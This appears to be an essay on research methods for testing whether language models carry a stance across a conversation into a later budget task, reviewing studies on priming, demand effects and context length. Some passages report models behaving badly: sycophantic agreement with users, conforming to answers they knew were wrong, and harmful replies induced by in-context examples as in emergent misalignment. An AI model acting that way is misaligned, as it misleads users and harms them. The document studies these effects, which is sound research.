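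With different names, every model's Leak-Rate stayed above 50 per cent, and four of the nine models leaked more than when the names matched. A model's guess about Henry therefore cannot explain its answer about Michael. The model may have treated neighbouring sentences as related, as human readers often do, but that is also a form of association and does not require the model to have a view about koalas.

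Chen and colleagues found much the same with gender stereotypes. They asked models for the likely gender of a person who, for example, shopped at a cosmetics store or merely walked past it. Across 124 stereotyped concepts, incidental contact shifted answers towards the stereotype 73 per cent as much as direct involvement did. Next-word probabilities from the four base models gave a similar ratio, 81 per cent. Incidental contact with concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent. The prompts were short and in English, so the size of the effect after an hour of conversation is unknown.

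This suggests a test, because the effect of a stance should depend on who holds it, whereas the effect of an association need not. If Henry thinks that animals should not be made to suffer for convenience, Michael has no reason to budget accordingly. In the city experiment, the conversation could contain the full case for both views. In one version, the assistant ends up with the strict view and an official in another town holds the opposite view. In the other version, they swap. Both versions contain the same arguments, topics and emotional language. In the equations for the mirror condition, this makes w(pro) and w(con) equal, so half the difference between the two budgets estimates s, the effect of the position.

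The user should stay neutral in both versions, because models respond strongly to the user's opinion. *BASIL* (2025) found that a user's stated belief shifted models' answers far more than the same belief from a third party. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), seven models agreed with an opinion more often when it was written in the first person rather than the third, by 13.6 per cent on average. If the shift shrinks when the experimenter attributes the strict view to a stranger instead of the user, the cause may only be reduced sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers templates that attribute one answer to the user, a friend, an expert or several independent sources. A friend is a safer comparison than an expert, because an expert's opinion is also evidence.

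Either result of the changed-holder test is ambiguous. If the budgets are the same in both versions, one of the arguments may still have persuaded the model, regardless of who agreed with it in the text. If the budgets differ, the model may be repeating a position from its own earlier messages, since words there may influence it more than the same words elsewhere. The test also requires the experimenter to script the assistant's conclusion, whereas in a real conversation the model would produce its own.

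### Irrelevant text and political answers

Shifts on an opinion questionnaire can look even more like changes of stance. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) used the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements and gives an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). They put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement. Six articles were about everyday objects, six about music genres and six about American presidents.

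The models answered in free text, and another model, which matched a human annotator on 91 per cent of a sample of 200, converted each answer into a degree of agreement. For each paragraph, the researchers combined ten wordings of the question with four instructions that pressed the model to take a side, which gave 40 scores from 2,480 answers. They fitted a linear mixed model, a regression that here accounts for some wordings and instructions producing higher scores whatever the paragraph says.

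The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse, because the original took no clear position in about 35 per cent of its answers. The table gives selected economic shifts. The last column subtracts 0.90, the average shift for the paragraphs on the six objects, which serve as a placebo.

| Wikipedia paragraph | Shift from no paragraph | Shift from the average object |
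|---|---|---|
| Table | +1.19 | +0.29 |
| Chair | +0.55 | −0.35 |
| Classical music | +1.01 | +0.11 |
| Reggae | −0.16 | −1.06 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +4.35 |
| Bill Clinton | −0.07 | −0.97 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −2.48 |

A description of a table moved the answers more than a point to the right, even though it contains no argument about taxes. For comparison, the test's publishers placed Trump and Hillary Clinton about one point apart on this axis in 2016. A one-point shift on this test after a political essay would therefore be poor evidence of a stance. The descriptions of all six objects moved the score to the right, four of them significantly, which suggests the cause was something the paragraphs shared, such as their encyclopaedic style, rather than the objects themselves. With the object descriptions as the baseline, Obama's paragraph has a larger effect, and the effect of Bill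 Clinton's is no longer close to zero.

The 5.25-point shift for Trump is too large to be the effect of adding just any paragraph, but it is not clearly persuasion either. The paragraph was biographical, and the model often answered by imitating him, starting one reply with "Folks, let me tell you". It also answered one question "as a sink". The object effect does not generalise to every model, since none of the six objects produced a significant economic shift on Mistral 7B. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the effect of irrelevant text on the model under test.

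### Different words and different languages

The direct way to control for lexical priming is to use an induction that shares no content words with the probe task. The experimenter lists the words in the task and the scoring guide, adds their variants, and writes the argument without them. For the city budget task, the argument for the strict view could discuss farms and laboratories without mentioning shelters, pounds, wildlife or pests. If the shift still appears, repetition of those words did not cause it.

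A topic can carry over even without shared words. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) found that a secret word's theme was detectable in stories that never contained the word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found that when models had to avoid a concept, a statistical classifier could still detect it in their internal activity, even when the prompt described the concept without naming it. Rewriting an argument to avoid shared words may also weaken it, so the experimenter should check in separate runs that the rewritten version still changes the model's stated position.

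Running the probe task in another language removes most shared words and leaves the induction unchanged. After an argument in English, the user could ask for the budget in Portuguese. The two parts would still share a topic, names, figures and words that look alike in both languages. Gonen and colleagues found leakage with GPT-4o in Chinese and Hebrew, and in prompts that began in one of those languages and ended in English. Human raters put the Leak-Rate in these four settings between 70.6 and 78.4 per cent, about the same as in English. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that grammar carries over too, with structural priming (one sentence's grammatical form affecting the next) in both directions between English and other languages.

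The language of the prompt alone can also change the answer. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), English prompts often produced more emotionally intense text than Chinese ones. Each language therefore needs its own comparison condition. The experimenter should subtract the Portuguese budget after matched text from the Portuguese budget after the strict argument, and never subtract an English budget from a Portuguese one.

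### Matching the tone

Tone matters more for some probe tasks than for others. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing emotions such as fear or anger before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy barely changed on mathematics and medicine but varied more on questions about social situations. Budgets have no correct answer to constrain the model's response, so tone may affect them more than any of these benchmarks.

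Two opposing arguments are hard to match in tone, because a case against suffering has to mention suffering. The alternative is to write each argument in both a grim and a calm version. In the mirror example, the strict argument was grim and led to 7 per cent for animals, while the opposite argument was calm and led to 6. Suppose that the two missing versions give these results:

| | Grim | Calm |
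|---|---|---|
| Strict argument | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Opposite argument | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The strict argument adds 0.2 points compared with the opposite one when tone is fixed, and the grim tone adds 0.8 when position is fixed. Tone therefore accounts for four fifths of the original one-point difference, and the mirror contrast for position alone falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This design is limited because a calm argument may also be less convincing. If the strict argument worked only in its grim version, the experimenter could not tell whether the grim tone had persuaded the model or had affected the model's budget without persuading it.

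### Masking sentences and adjusting for similarity

A long induction text, such as a book, is impractical to rewrite, but the experimenter can mask the sentences most closely related to the probe task. Geng and colleagues did this for long political readings and found that the shift did not consistently shrink. Masking is imprecise because embedding similarity finds sentences about the same subject, which may not be the ones that support the position. A sentence about fairness might make the whole argument without mentioning a budget or an animal. The model may also infer the missing content from the remaining text, and removing many sentences makes the reading shorter or less coherent.

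A statistical adjustment leaves the text as it is. The experimenter measures the similarity *S* between a text and the topic of animals, and fits

Y = α + βP + γS + error,

where *P* is 1 after the strict argument and 0 after the matched text. The coefficient β then estimates the effect of the position among texts that are equally close to the topic.

If *S* is computed from the model's output, adjusting for it can remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose the position adds half a point to the animals' share, and 0.3 of this comes from a new line for retiring the police horses. The line follows from the strict view, but it also makes the budget more similar to the topic. The regression may therefore attribute the 0.3 to similarity and only the remaining 0.2 to the position.

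Measuring *S* on the induction avoids this problem, because the induction exists before the model writes anything. The regression then requires many versions of both the strict argument and the matched text, some closer to the topic than others. With only one text on each side, *S* and *P* change together, and the regression cannot separate their effects. Even with many versions, the adjustment removes only the part of topical priming that the embeddings capture.

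## Ruling out implied instructions and pattern continuation

An argument that shares no words with the budget task can still indicate what the user would like to see in the budget. The model may also keep conceding because the context window contains an hour of its concessions. Both effects can occur without the model adopting a stance, and changing the vocabulary does not remove them.

### Demand characteristics

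The first problem is what Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called demand characteristics. When Orne asked acquaintances for a favour and then requested five push-ups, they typically replied "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?" Orne argued that volunteers want to be good subjects, so they try to work out the study's purpose and help it succeed. In an early study of hypnosis, the predicted effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis.

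The props of an experiment can be enough to change how participants behave. Orne left people for four hours in a quiet, well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, as in experiments on sensory deprivation. The other group had no button and were told they were controls. The groups differed in the direction expected from sensory deprivation on 13 of 14 measures, but only six differences were significant, even at the lenient 10 per cent level.

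The procedure can also be a cue. Orne remarked that even the dullest student expects a change when the same test is given before and after a treatment. Carryover experiments usually have this design. Running the two budgets in separate conversations removes the cue, because neither conversation contains the repetition.

Language models are unusual experimental subjects in two ways. Their training text contains descriptions of famous experiments and the results, so a model may have learned how subjects are expected to behave. Developers also train chat models to infer what a user wants and provide it, which makes pleasing the experimenter close to the training objective, whereas a student volunteer has other motives too.

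### How large the problem is in people

There is good evidence that demand effects can be small in human surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This made no detectable difference to the results. A 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another, but only among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, changed participants' beliefs about the researchers' aims in 11 standard tasks. Their bounds on the demand effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

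These results are only weakly reassuring about models. Mummolo and Peterson think that inattention keeps survey participants from acting on the hypothesis, because many could not pick it from a list minutes after reading it. A model has the hypothesis in its context window when it answers, and its training favours following implied instructions. It may therefore behave more like the workers who were offered a bonus.

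Their method does transfer. The experimenter adds a statement of the hypothesis to half the runs in each condition and calculates

D = [Y(strict, told) − Y(matched, told)] − [Y(strict, untold) − Y(matched, untold)].

Suppose that, as before, the model gives animals 7 per cent of the budget after the strict argument and 6.5 per cent after the matched text when the prompt does not mention the researchers' expectation. When the prompt adds that the researchers expect the argument to raise spending on animals, the figures are 8.4 and 6.6 per cent. Then D = 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 percentage points, so the budget responds to a stated expectation. This does not show that a hint produced the original half-point difference. D = 0 would also be ambiguous, because the model might have guessed the hypothesis without being told.

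Stating the opposite expectation is more informative, and Mummolo and Peterson did this in two of their experiments. If the experimenter tells the model that the argument should lower spending on animals and the half-point difference remains, the difference is unlikely to come from the model fitting its answers to the hypothesis.

### PsyAgentBench

The most direct test on models is PsyAgentBench, which Bose (2026) describes in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. It repeats classic psychology experiments while varying three things in combination. The prompt either names the experiment or, in what Bose calls the blind condition, presents the same task as routine work. The task is either the textbook version or one with the same structure and invented content. The system prompt contains either no persona or a sentence describing an agreeable or sceptical person. Bose released 41,904 trials,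 including those from two experiments that did not work as planned.

The clearest results concern conformity. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line. Several confederates gave the same wrong answer first, and about a third of the participants' answers followed the group. In Bose's version, scripted agents write the wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model replies, and the invented task uses strings of symbols instead of lines. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each model followed the group, with 120 trials per cell.

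| Prompt and task | gpt-oss-120B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, textbook | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Blind, invented | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Named, textbook | 83.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Named, invented | 39.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Named, textbook, agreeable persona | 96.7 | 46.2 | 10.0 |
| Named, invented, agreeable persona | 85.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from zero to more than twice the human rate. In its explanations, the model gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. Without a persona, naming the experiment had no effect on either Llama model. With the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group on 46.2 per cent of textbook trials but only 3.8 per cent of invented ones, which suggests that it was reproducing a known experiment. The comparison is imperfect because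 the Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when they answered alone.

Bose leaves open why the label had an effect. The model may have recognised the experiment and acted as a subject should, or it may have treated the name as an instruction. A prompt that announces a replication of "the Asch conformity experiment" names the behaviour under study, so a compliant model could conform for that reason. A wrong label would help to separate these explanations. Suppose the model is told that the line task is an anchoring study. If it still conforms, it has recognised the task, and if it stops, it was following the label. Bose has not yet run this test.

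The existing results count against the simplest version of each reading. The word "conformity" is the same instruction whether the task uses lines or symbols, yet gpt-oss-120B conformed half as often with symbols. The label also did not produce the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a bad project because of money already spent, which stayed at or near zero in every condition. As for pattern continuation, the blind textbook task kept Asch's famous set-up and produced no conformity, so if any of the models recognised it, recognition alone was not enough to make them conform.

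An experimenter studying carryover doesn't have to settle this, because on both readings the prompt indicated how the model should behave, and the remedy is to leave the experiment's name out. The framing experiment supports the same remedy. It measures how much more often the model chooses a safe option when the prompt describes the outcomes as gains than when it describes them as losses. On gpt-oss-120B without a persona, the difference was 2 percentage points when the prompt was blind, 62 when it named the experiment, and 79 when it named the experiment and used an invented scenario. Adding a sentence describing a sceptical person reversed the effect in both versions that named the experiment. Each version used a single scenario, and Bose ran the framing experiment on only one model, so the exact figures may not generalise.

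### Continuing a pattern

A model can continue a pattern without inferring what anyone wants. Simhi and colleagues isolated this effect in a Llama 3.1 model by keeping the question the same and changing only what the model had done just before. The model's tendency to repeat its previous behavior was stronger for refusal and sycophancy than for factual errors.

Pattern continuation can also look like a change of character. Training a model on narrow bad advice can cause emergent misalignment, and Afonin and colleagues found that narrow bad examples in the context window can produce broadly bad answers without any training. Judged by the criteria for stance transfer, this looks like a strong result, since a reckless attitude seems to have carried over to questions unrelated to the examples.

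Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested how much the way a prompt presents harmful examples affects a model's replies. They used sets of eight answers containing either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, with ten separate sets for each subject. In one condition, the answers appeared in a series of questions and replies that ended with a space for the model's next reply. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as extracts from documents to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 other questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded its replies for harm and coherence. People who didn't know the condition checked a sample of the grades.

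The examples had far more effect as a pattern to continue than as documents. Across all 64 questions, the rate of harmful answers was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports, and all ten sets showed a gap. The table uses only the 35 questions that did not touch on money or physical risk. Its last two rows come from a follow-up experiment that added a request to continue in the documents' style and attitude.

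| Content and presentation | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers as earlier replies | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| The same answers as documents | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Harmful documents with a request to continue | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe documents of the same length with a request to continue | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Harmful content was necessary, as the last row shows, but reading it had almost no effect by itself. The question-and-answer layout does not explain the result either, because harmful answers in that layout had no effect when the prompt labelled them as bad examples or other people's cases.

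Liu, Wang and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap in Grok 4.1 and a weaker effect in Kimi K2.5, but none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Grok's behaviour depended on the apparent author of the text. When a request to continue followed harmful text in Grok's own earlier messages, its answers were harmful 35.2 per cent of the time for finance and 19.0 per cent for sports. When the same text came from a software tool, the rate stayed below 2 per cent. Gemini continued the text similarly in both cases. Because models differ so much, experimenters have to test for continuation on the model they are studying.

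The first condition could have induced a reckless stance where the second did not, because the model has apparently endorsed the words in its own earlier messages, while a document belongs to somebody else. The results don't exclude this, and Liu, Wang and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following would predict the same results. If a shift survives when the earlier text is presented as a document, then the model did not need a pattern of its own to continue. If the shift disappears, the cause may have been either continuation or a stance.

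### Controls for the city experiment

The first control is a cover task, which gives the model an ordinary reason for the budget. Studies of people can use a cover story that is true but broad. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, recruited writers for research on "how people use AI writing tools" but was testing whether a warning about AI detection would change their writing. For the budget, the user could say that the finance committee needs a draft by Thursday and list every department in the same detail. The cover task's wording has to be identical in every condition.

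The second control is to remove all mention of the study's purpose from the system prompt and from less obvious places, such as file names and the answer format. A form with a field called "animal_welfare_share" reveals the hypothesis even if the request never mentions animals.

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues against hiding an experiment's design from the model, because a blind prompt is ambiguous and the model may fill the gaps differently in each condition. After the strict argument, for instance, it might treat the budget as one for a city that has already adopted the strict view. The paper is about using models to predict human behavior, whereas in a carryover experiment the gap-filling is one of the things under study. Still, the cover task should state the facts a treasurer would need, including that the council has adopted no new policy. Too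 much detail can also cause problems, since the paper found that models give explicitly mentioned factors more weight than people would.

Invented content, the third control, stops the model from recalling a published experiment or a real city's accounts, but it can also make leakage worse. Bose tested anchoring, the effect of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. The number had no effect when gpt-oss-120B could recall the answer, but when the quantity was invented, the model essentially repeated the number. Bose points out that this may be rational, because the prompt contained nothing else to go on. An invented city poses the same problem, since an hour about animals may be most of the information the model has about it. Adding last year's spending would give the model something better to use, but it would also keep every budget closer to last year's and could hide a small shift.

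In the fourth control, the experimenter quotes the whole transcript in a new conversation, describes it as a record of a resident talking to another assistant, and then gives the cover task. This keeps the words, topic, position and concessions, but the concessions are no longer the model's own. Suppose the budget gives animals 7 per cent after the real conversation, 6.9 after the quoted one and 6.5 after the matched text. Continuation of the model's own behaviour can then account for at most 0.1 of the 0.5 percentage point difference between the real conversation and the matched text. If the quoted version gave 6.5, the experimenter would need a further comparison, such as the placebo in which the model makes concessions about parking for an hour.

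Having a different speaker give the probe task separates the stance from the first user's wishes. A message could say that someone from the treasurer's office is taking over the conversation and has not read it. A model that was only pleasing the first user then has less reason to favour the pound, while a model that holds the strict view has as much reason as before. The new speaker also brings new implied wishes, probably for economy, so the same change has to appear after the matched text. The control is weaker if the model treats every message in the user's position as coming from one person. The experimenter can check for this by asking the model, in separate runs, who requested the budget.

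### Asking the model to guess the hypothesis

After these changes, the experimenter still needs to check whether subjects can guess the study's purpose. Tabach ended each session by asking participants what they thought the study was about, and nobody guessed. Orne objected that subjects may hide what they know when asked such questions, because both they and the experimenter want the data to be usable. He also objected that subjects may work out the hypothesis afterwards from their own behaviour. A model that has just given the pound extra money could easily do this.

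Orne's alternative was to show the materials to people who never took part and ask them what the experiment was for. With a model this takes one separate set of runs:

1. Give a fresh copy of the model the full conversation and the budget request, but no budget.
2. Ask what the exchange might be for, without suggesting that it is an experiment.
3. Then say that it is an experiment, and ask what the researcher expects to happen. Require a guess.
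4. Ask what budget a helpful subject would produce.
5. Repeat this for the matched text and the mirror condition, and have someone who does not know the condition score the guesses.

The answers to the fourth step are the most useful. If the model predicts that a helpful subject's score would rise by half a point, and the real runs show the same rise, demand characteristics could explain the whole result. Orne made the same comparison with people and called it an approximation rather than a proof. The difference between conditions matters more than the overall rate of correct guesses. If the model predicts extra money for animals after both the strict argument and the matched text, demand should affect both conditions similarly, so much of its effect should cancel.

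A correct guess about a study's hypothesis doesn't show that the model used the hypothesis. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the studies they had just simulated. One was Joshua Knobe's study, which found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the study in every run and gpt-oss-120B in 5 per cent of runs, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. DeepSeek identified the trust game, an economics experiment about sending money to a stranger, in 95 per cent of runs and gpt-oss in 65 per cent, but both reproduced the human result poorly. Rewording the materials or replacing the names changed the match with human results by at most 5.2 percentage points.

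Recognition was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the expected behaviour, although this comparison covers only two models and two studies. A model's failure to guess the hypothesis is also weak evidence that hints in the conversation had no effect, because a hint might affect the budget without the model being able to describe it. The told and untold runs are a better test because they measure the budget itself.

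### Why "ignore the earlier task" is a poor control

Telling the model that the budget has nothing to do with the earlier discussion points it back to that discussion just before the probe task. It also hints that the experimenter cares about the connection, since people rarely say that two things are unrelated unless somebody might connect them. GPT-4o received an "unrelated task" instruction of this kind in the essay-writing experiment.

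Knowing what the experimenter expects could push responses toward that expectation or away from it. Orne noticed that subjects who became fully aware of the expectation sometimes made an extra effort to be honest. A model might likewise cut the pound's funding to show that the argument had not influenced it, which would hide a real transfer.

Telling a model to ignore something doesn't reliably work either. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models that grade answers give scores closer to earlier scores in the prompt even when told to disregard them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites a similar result for GPT-4 and Gemini on estimation tasks, where telling the models to ignore an arbitrary number did not fully remove its influence.

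Telling a model to avoid a concept may even strengthen that concept. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction, and that longer distracting text made the rebound stronger. Ramnauth and Scassellati could still detect forbidden concepts inside models, and did so more easily than for concepts the prompt never mentioned.

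This risk is easy to exaggerate. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and forbade that word. The model still used the word in 5 per cent of samples when it was initially an unlikely answer and in 44 per cent when it was initially a very likely one. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of the prompts where the model failed and in 13 per cent of those where it succeeded. Most failures happened because the instruction suppressed the word too weakly, and only a minority fit the idea that naming the word had primed it. For the city, this suggests that the instruction would work least well after an hour that has made animals a likely subject, which is when it is most needed.

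*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) draws on a distinction between telling a model to ignore information and preventing its access to it. Preventing access is the reliable method for a grader, but in a carryover experiment it would remove the induction and leave only the condition with no earlier text. It is usually better to move to the cover task without comment. If the experiment needs an instruction, perhaps because an earlier study used one, the instruction should refer to "the conversation so far" without naming animals and appear in every condition. Repeating the runs without the instruction would show whether it changed the result.

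## Controlling for context length, position and earlier answers

When the conversation moves to the budget without comment, everything said earlier stays in the context window. The length of that earlier text, its distance from the budget request and the answers it contains can all change the budget, and any such change can be mistaken for an effect of the strict view.

A long conversation may raise the animal pound's share of the budget whatever its topic. Late in the conversation, the model may fail to retrieve last year's figures and divide some of the money evenly, which favours small lines such as the pound's. If the system prompt includes an instruction to stay close to last year's budget, that instruction may have less effect after an hour of talk. Recency matters too, because the argument usually ends just before the budget request, and its last few sentences may have more influence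 than the rest. The model may also stay consistent with an answer it has already given.

### Length and the choice of filler

The measured effect of length depends heavily on what fills the extra space. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) masked the filler, so the model could not attend to it, but the relevant text stayed just as far from the question. Performance still fell by at least 7.9 per cent with 30,000 masked tokens, which suggested that length alone reduces performance.

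Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether masking is a fair substitute for length. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to find a four-digit code in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, it was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time when the neutral filler was visible, but only 48 to 54 per cent when the same filler was masked. Masking creates long gaps that don't occur in training, which may explain the drop. Filler that imitated the sentence containing the code, and sometimes gave a rival code, cut accuracy to 11 to 21 per cent at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

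Neutral text may reduce accuracy more on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1 per cent without filler, 57.5 per cent with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text and 36.0 per cent with the same amount of blank space. The retrieval models had at most 3 billion parameters, and a budget task requires more than finding a number, but the results still support using ordinary visible text as filler. They also suggest keeping other cities' spending figures out of it, because the model could confuse them with the figures it needs.

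### Instructions that fade

*SEQUOR* (2026) measured how well models follow standing constraints over 50 turns. When users added or replaced constraints at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27 per cent from the first turn to the last. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

One proposed cause is dilution of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. According to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), if a model attends to every token equally, a prompt's share of attention falls as 1/t, where t is the context length. A 500-token system prompt would receive 25 per cent of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 2.5 per cent in one of 20,000. Real models don't attend to every token equally, so the formula describes a tendency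 but doesn't predict a rate.

An experimenter can limit this problem by repeating the relevant instructions in the budget request, which puts them equally close to the answer in every condition.

### AMEL: a history of earlier judgements

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", is the largest test of how a model's earlier answers affect its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions in three domains: whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each domain had 21 test items. The models judged each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements, which were 90 per cent "no", 90 per cent "yes", or evenly split. The study used ten repetitions per condition and 84,088 model calls in total.

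Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points towards "no". The size is correct for the score used, but the direction is not. After mostly-"no" and balanced histories, the score is the change in the share of "no" answers. After mostly-"yes" histories, it is the change in the share of "yes" answers. Converting all three to the same scale gives a different result:

| Earlier answers | Reported score | Change in the share of "yes" answers |
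|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

The reported −0.054 is the average of the middle column. Every kind of history made "yes" more likely, by an average of 8.9 points. Two other results in the paper are consistent with this. GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 0.13 for code in a fresh conversation, and both skewed histories raised it. The same model rejected an insulting comment all ten times in a fresh conversation but approved it all ten times after a mostly-"no" history.

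For a carryover experiment, this correction matters more than the size of the effect. The mirror contrast is ½(5.3 − 11.3) = −3 percentage points, so on average the models moved slightly away from the pattern in their earlier answers. Most of the shift came from having made earlier judgments, whatever the answers were. An experimenter who tested only the mostly-"yes" history would have found a rise of 5.3 points and could easily have mistaken it for carried-over agreement.

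Answers shifted more on items where the model was uncertain. Temkit measured uncertainty by how much the ten answers in the fresh conversation varied. The average score was −0.135 for the most uncertain items and −0.041 for items that always received the same answer. The effect sizes (mean score divided by standard deviation) were −0.36 and −0.15. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the shift, but some of that is due to chance. If a model answers "yes" half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by about 18 percentage points on average even when nothing has changed.

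Lengthening the history from 5 to 50 turns had almost no additional effect. The correlation between length and score was below 0.01 in absolute value, and it stayed small when Temkit analysed the three kinds of history separately. The study has no data below five turns, so the effect may have levelled off after one turn or after five. In a separate test of token probabilities, however, the effect didn't level off completely in Llama 3.2 3B. Going from 5 to 50 turns raised its probability of "yes" by a further 4 points after mostly-"no" histories and 13 points after mostly-"yes" ones.

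Position had no detectable effect either, but the test was unlikely to find one. Temkit put five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn conversation whose other 45 turns were balanced judgements. The share of "yes" answers rose by 36, 39 and 38 points respectively. Elsewhere in the paper, 50 balanced judgements raised the share on the same items by 30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 for Llama 3.2 3B, an average of 37.5. The five skewed turns therefore had no visible effect in any position, so the test cannot show whether their position matters.

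In the filler arm, Temkit replaced the 50 balanced judgements with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the rise in "yes" answers shrank from 30 points to 5, which is not significantly different from zero. For Llama, it shrank from 45 points to 18. Matching the number of turns is therefore not enough if one conversation asks for judgements and the other asks for facts. This arm covered only two models and one domain.

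Some answers, 7.09 per cent overall and 9.71 per cent in fresh conversations, could not be read as "yes" or "no". Temkit assigned all of them in the way that would most weaken the overall effect size of −0.17, then in the way that would most strengthen it, which gave a range of −0.32 to −0.03. Neither end is plausible, since every unreadable answer would have to lean the same way, but −0.03 is close to zero. The range also applies to the average that mixes directions, so it doesn't bound the shift towards "yes". An experimenter should count unusable budgets in each condition and make the same calculation for the animals' share.

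### Changing the task or the requirements

A change of task during a conversation can also affect a model's performance. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *LLM Task Interference*, giving four models six solved exercises of one kind and then a question of another. After exercises in summarising news, accuracy on algebra was 8 to 23 per cent lower than with no history, although for GPT-3.5 the uncertainty was larger than the drop. After exercises in classifying film reviews, Mistral 7B's accuracy on algebra was 12 per cent higher. When the final task was classifying film reviews, an unrelated history changed accuracy by less than 3 per cent in all but one case.

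They also measured sensitivity, the average of

log [P(r* | question) / P(r* | question, history)],

where r* is the answer the model gives without any history. A positive value means that the history made this answer less likely. The measure can detect influence before the answer itself changes, but it cannot show which way the answer moved, so it is no evidence of a stance.

*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) instead compares a history of another task with a history of the same task, which removes the effect of merely having a history. But solved exercises of the same kind can themselves improve accuracy. In the 2024 data, Mistral's accuracy on algebra rose by 33 per cent after algebra exercises and by 12 per cent after film reviews, compared with no history. Against the same-task baseline, the film reviews therefore appear to have lowered accuracy by about 16 per cent. A carryover experiment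 needs both baselines to separate interference from the absence of help from same-task examples.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes a good turn-matched control. In the study, users revised or withdrew requirements before asking for a final answer. The average score was 0.778 when one message gave the final requirements, and 0.469 when the model had to work them out from these conversations. The control gave the final requirements at the start and filled the remaining turns with neutral confirmations. The average score was then 0.734, so extra turns account for about 0.04 of the 0.31 loss.

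The remaining loss of 0.265 cannot be attributed to the revisions alone. The control presents the requirements together, whereas the changing conversation spreads them across many messages, and the two also differ in wording. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that the control rules out a general effect of long dialogue.

### The model's own earlier replies

An experimenter can test the influence of earlier replies by removing them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed conversations with the user's messages unchanged and replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On 264 conversations, this raised the final score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, the score still rose by 0.068, so the shorter context did not cause the improvement. In a larger sample, however, DeepSeek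 V3.2 scored 0.149 lower without its earlier replies.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. The effect of a replacement had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the final request (−0.005). This is better evidence against a simple recency effect than AMEL's position test, though the tasks had a known answer or reference text and nobody was trying to persuade the model.

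The city experiment can use the same replacement, keeping the user's arguments and substituting "Acknowledged" for the model's concessions at matched length. If the shift then disappears, it could have come from either consistency or a stance, as with the quoted transcript. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) controls for consistency alone by restating the model's previous answer without any argument. Here, the experimenter would show the model its first budget and ask for another. If the second budget barely changes even when a new fact should change it, the model is probably staying consistent with the first.

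### Drift that settles

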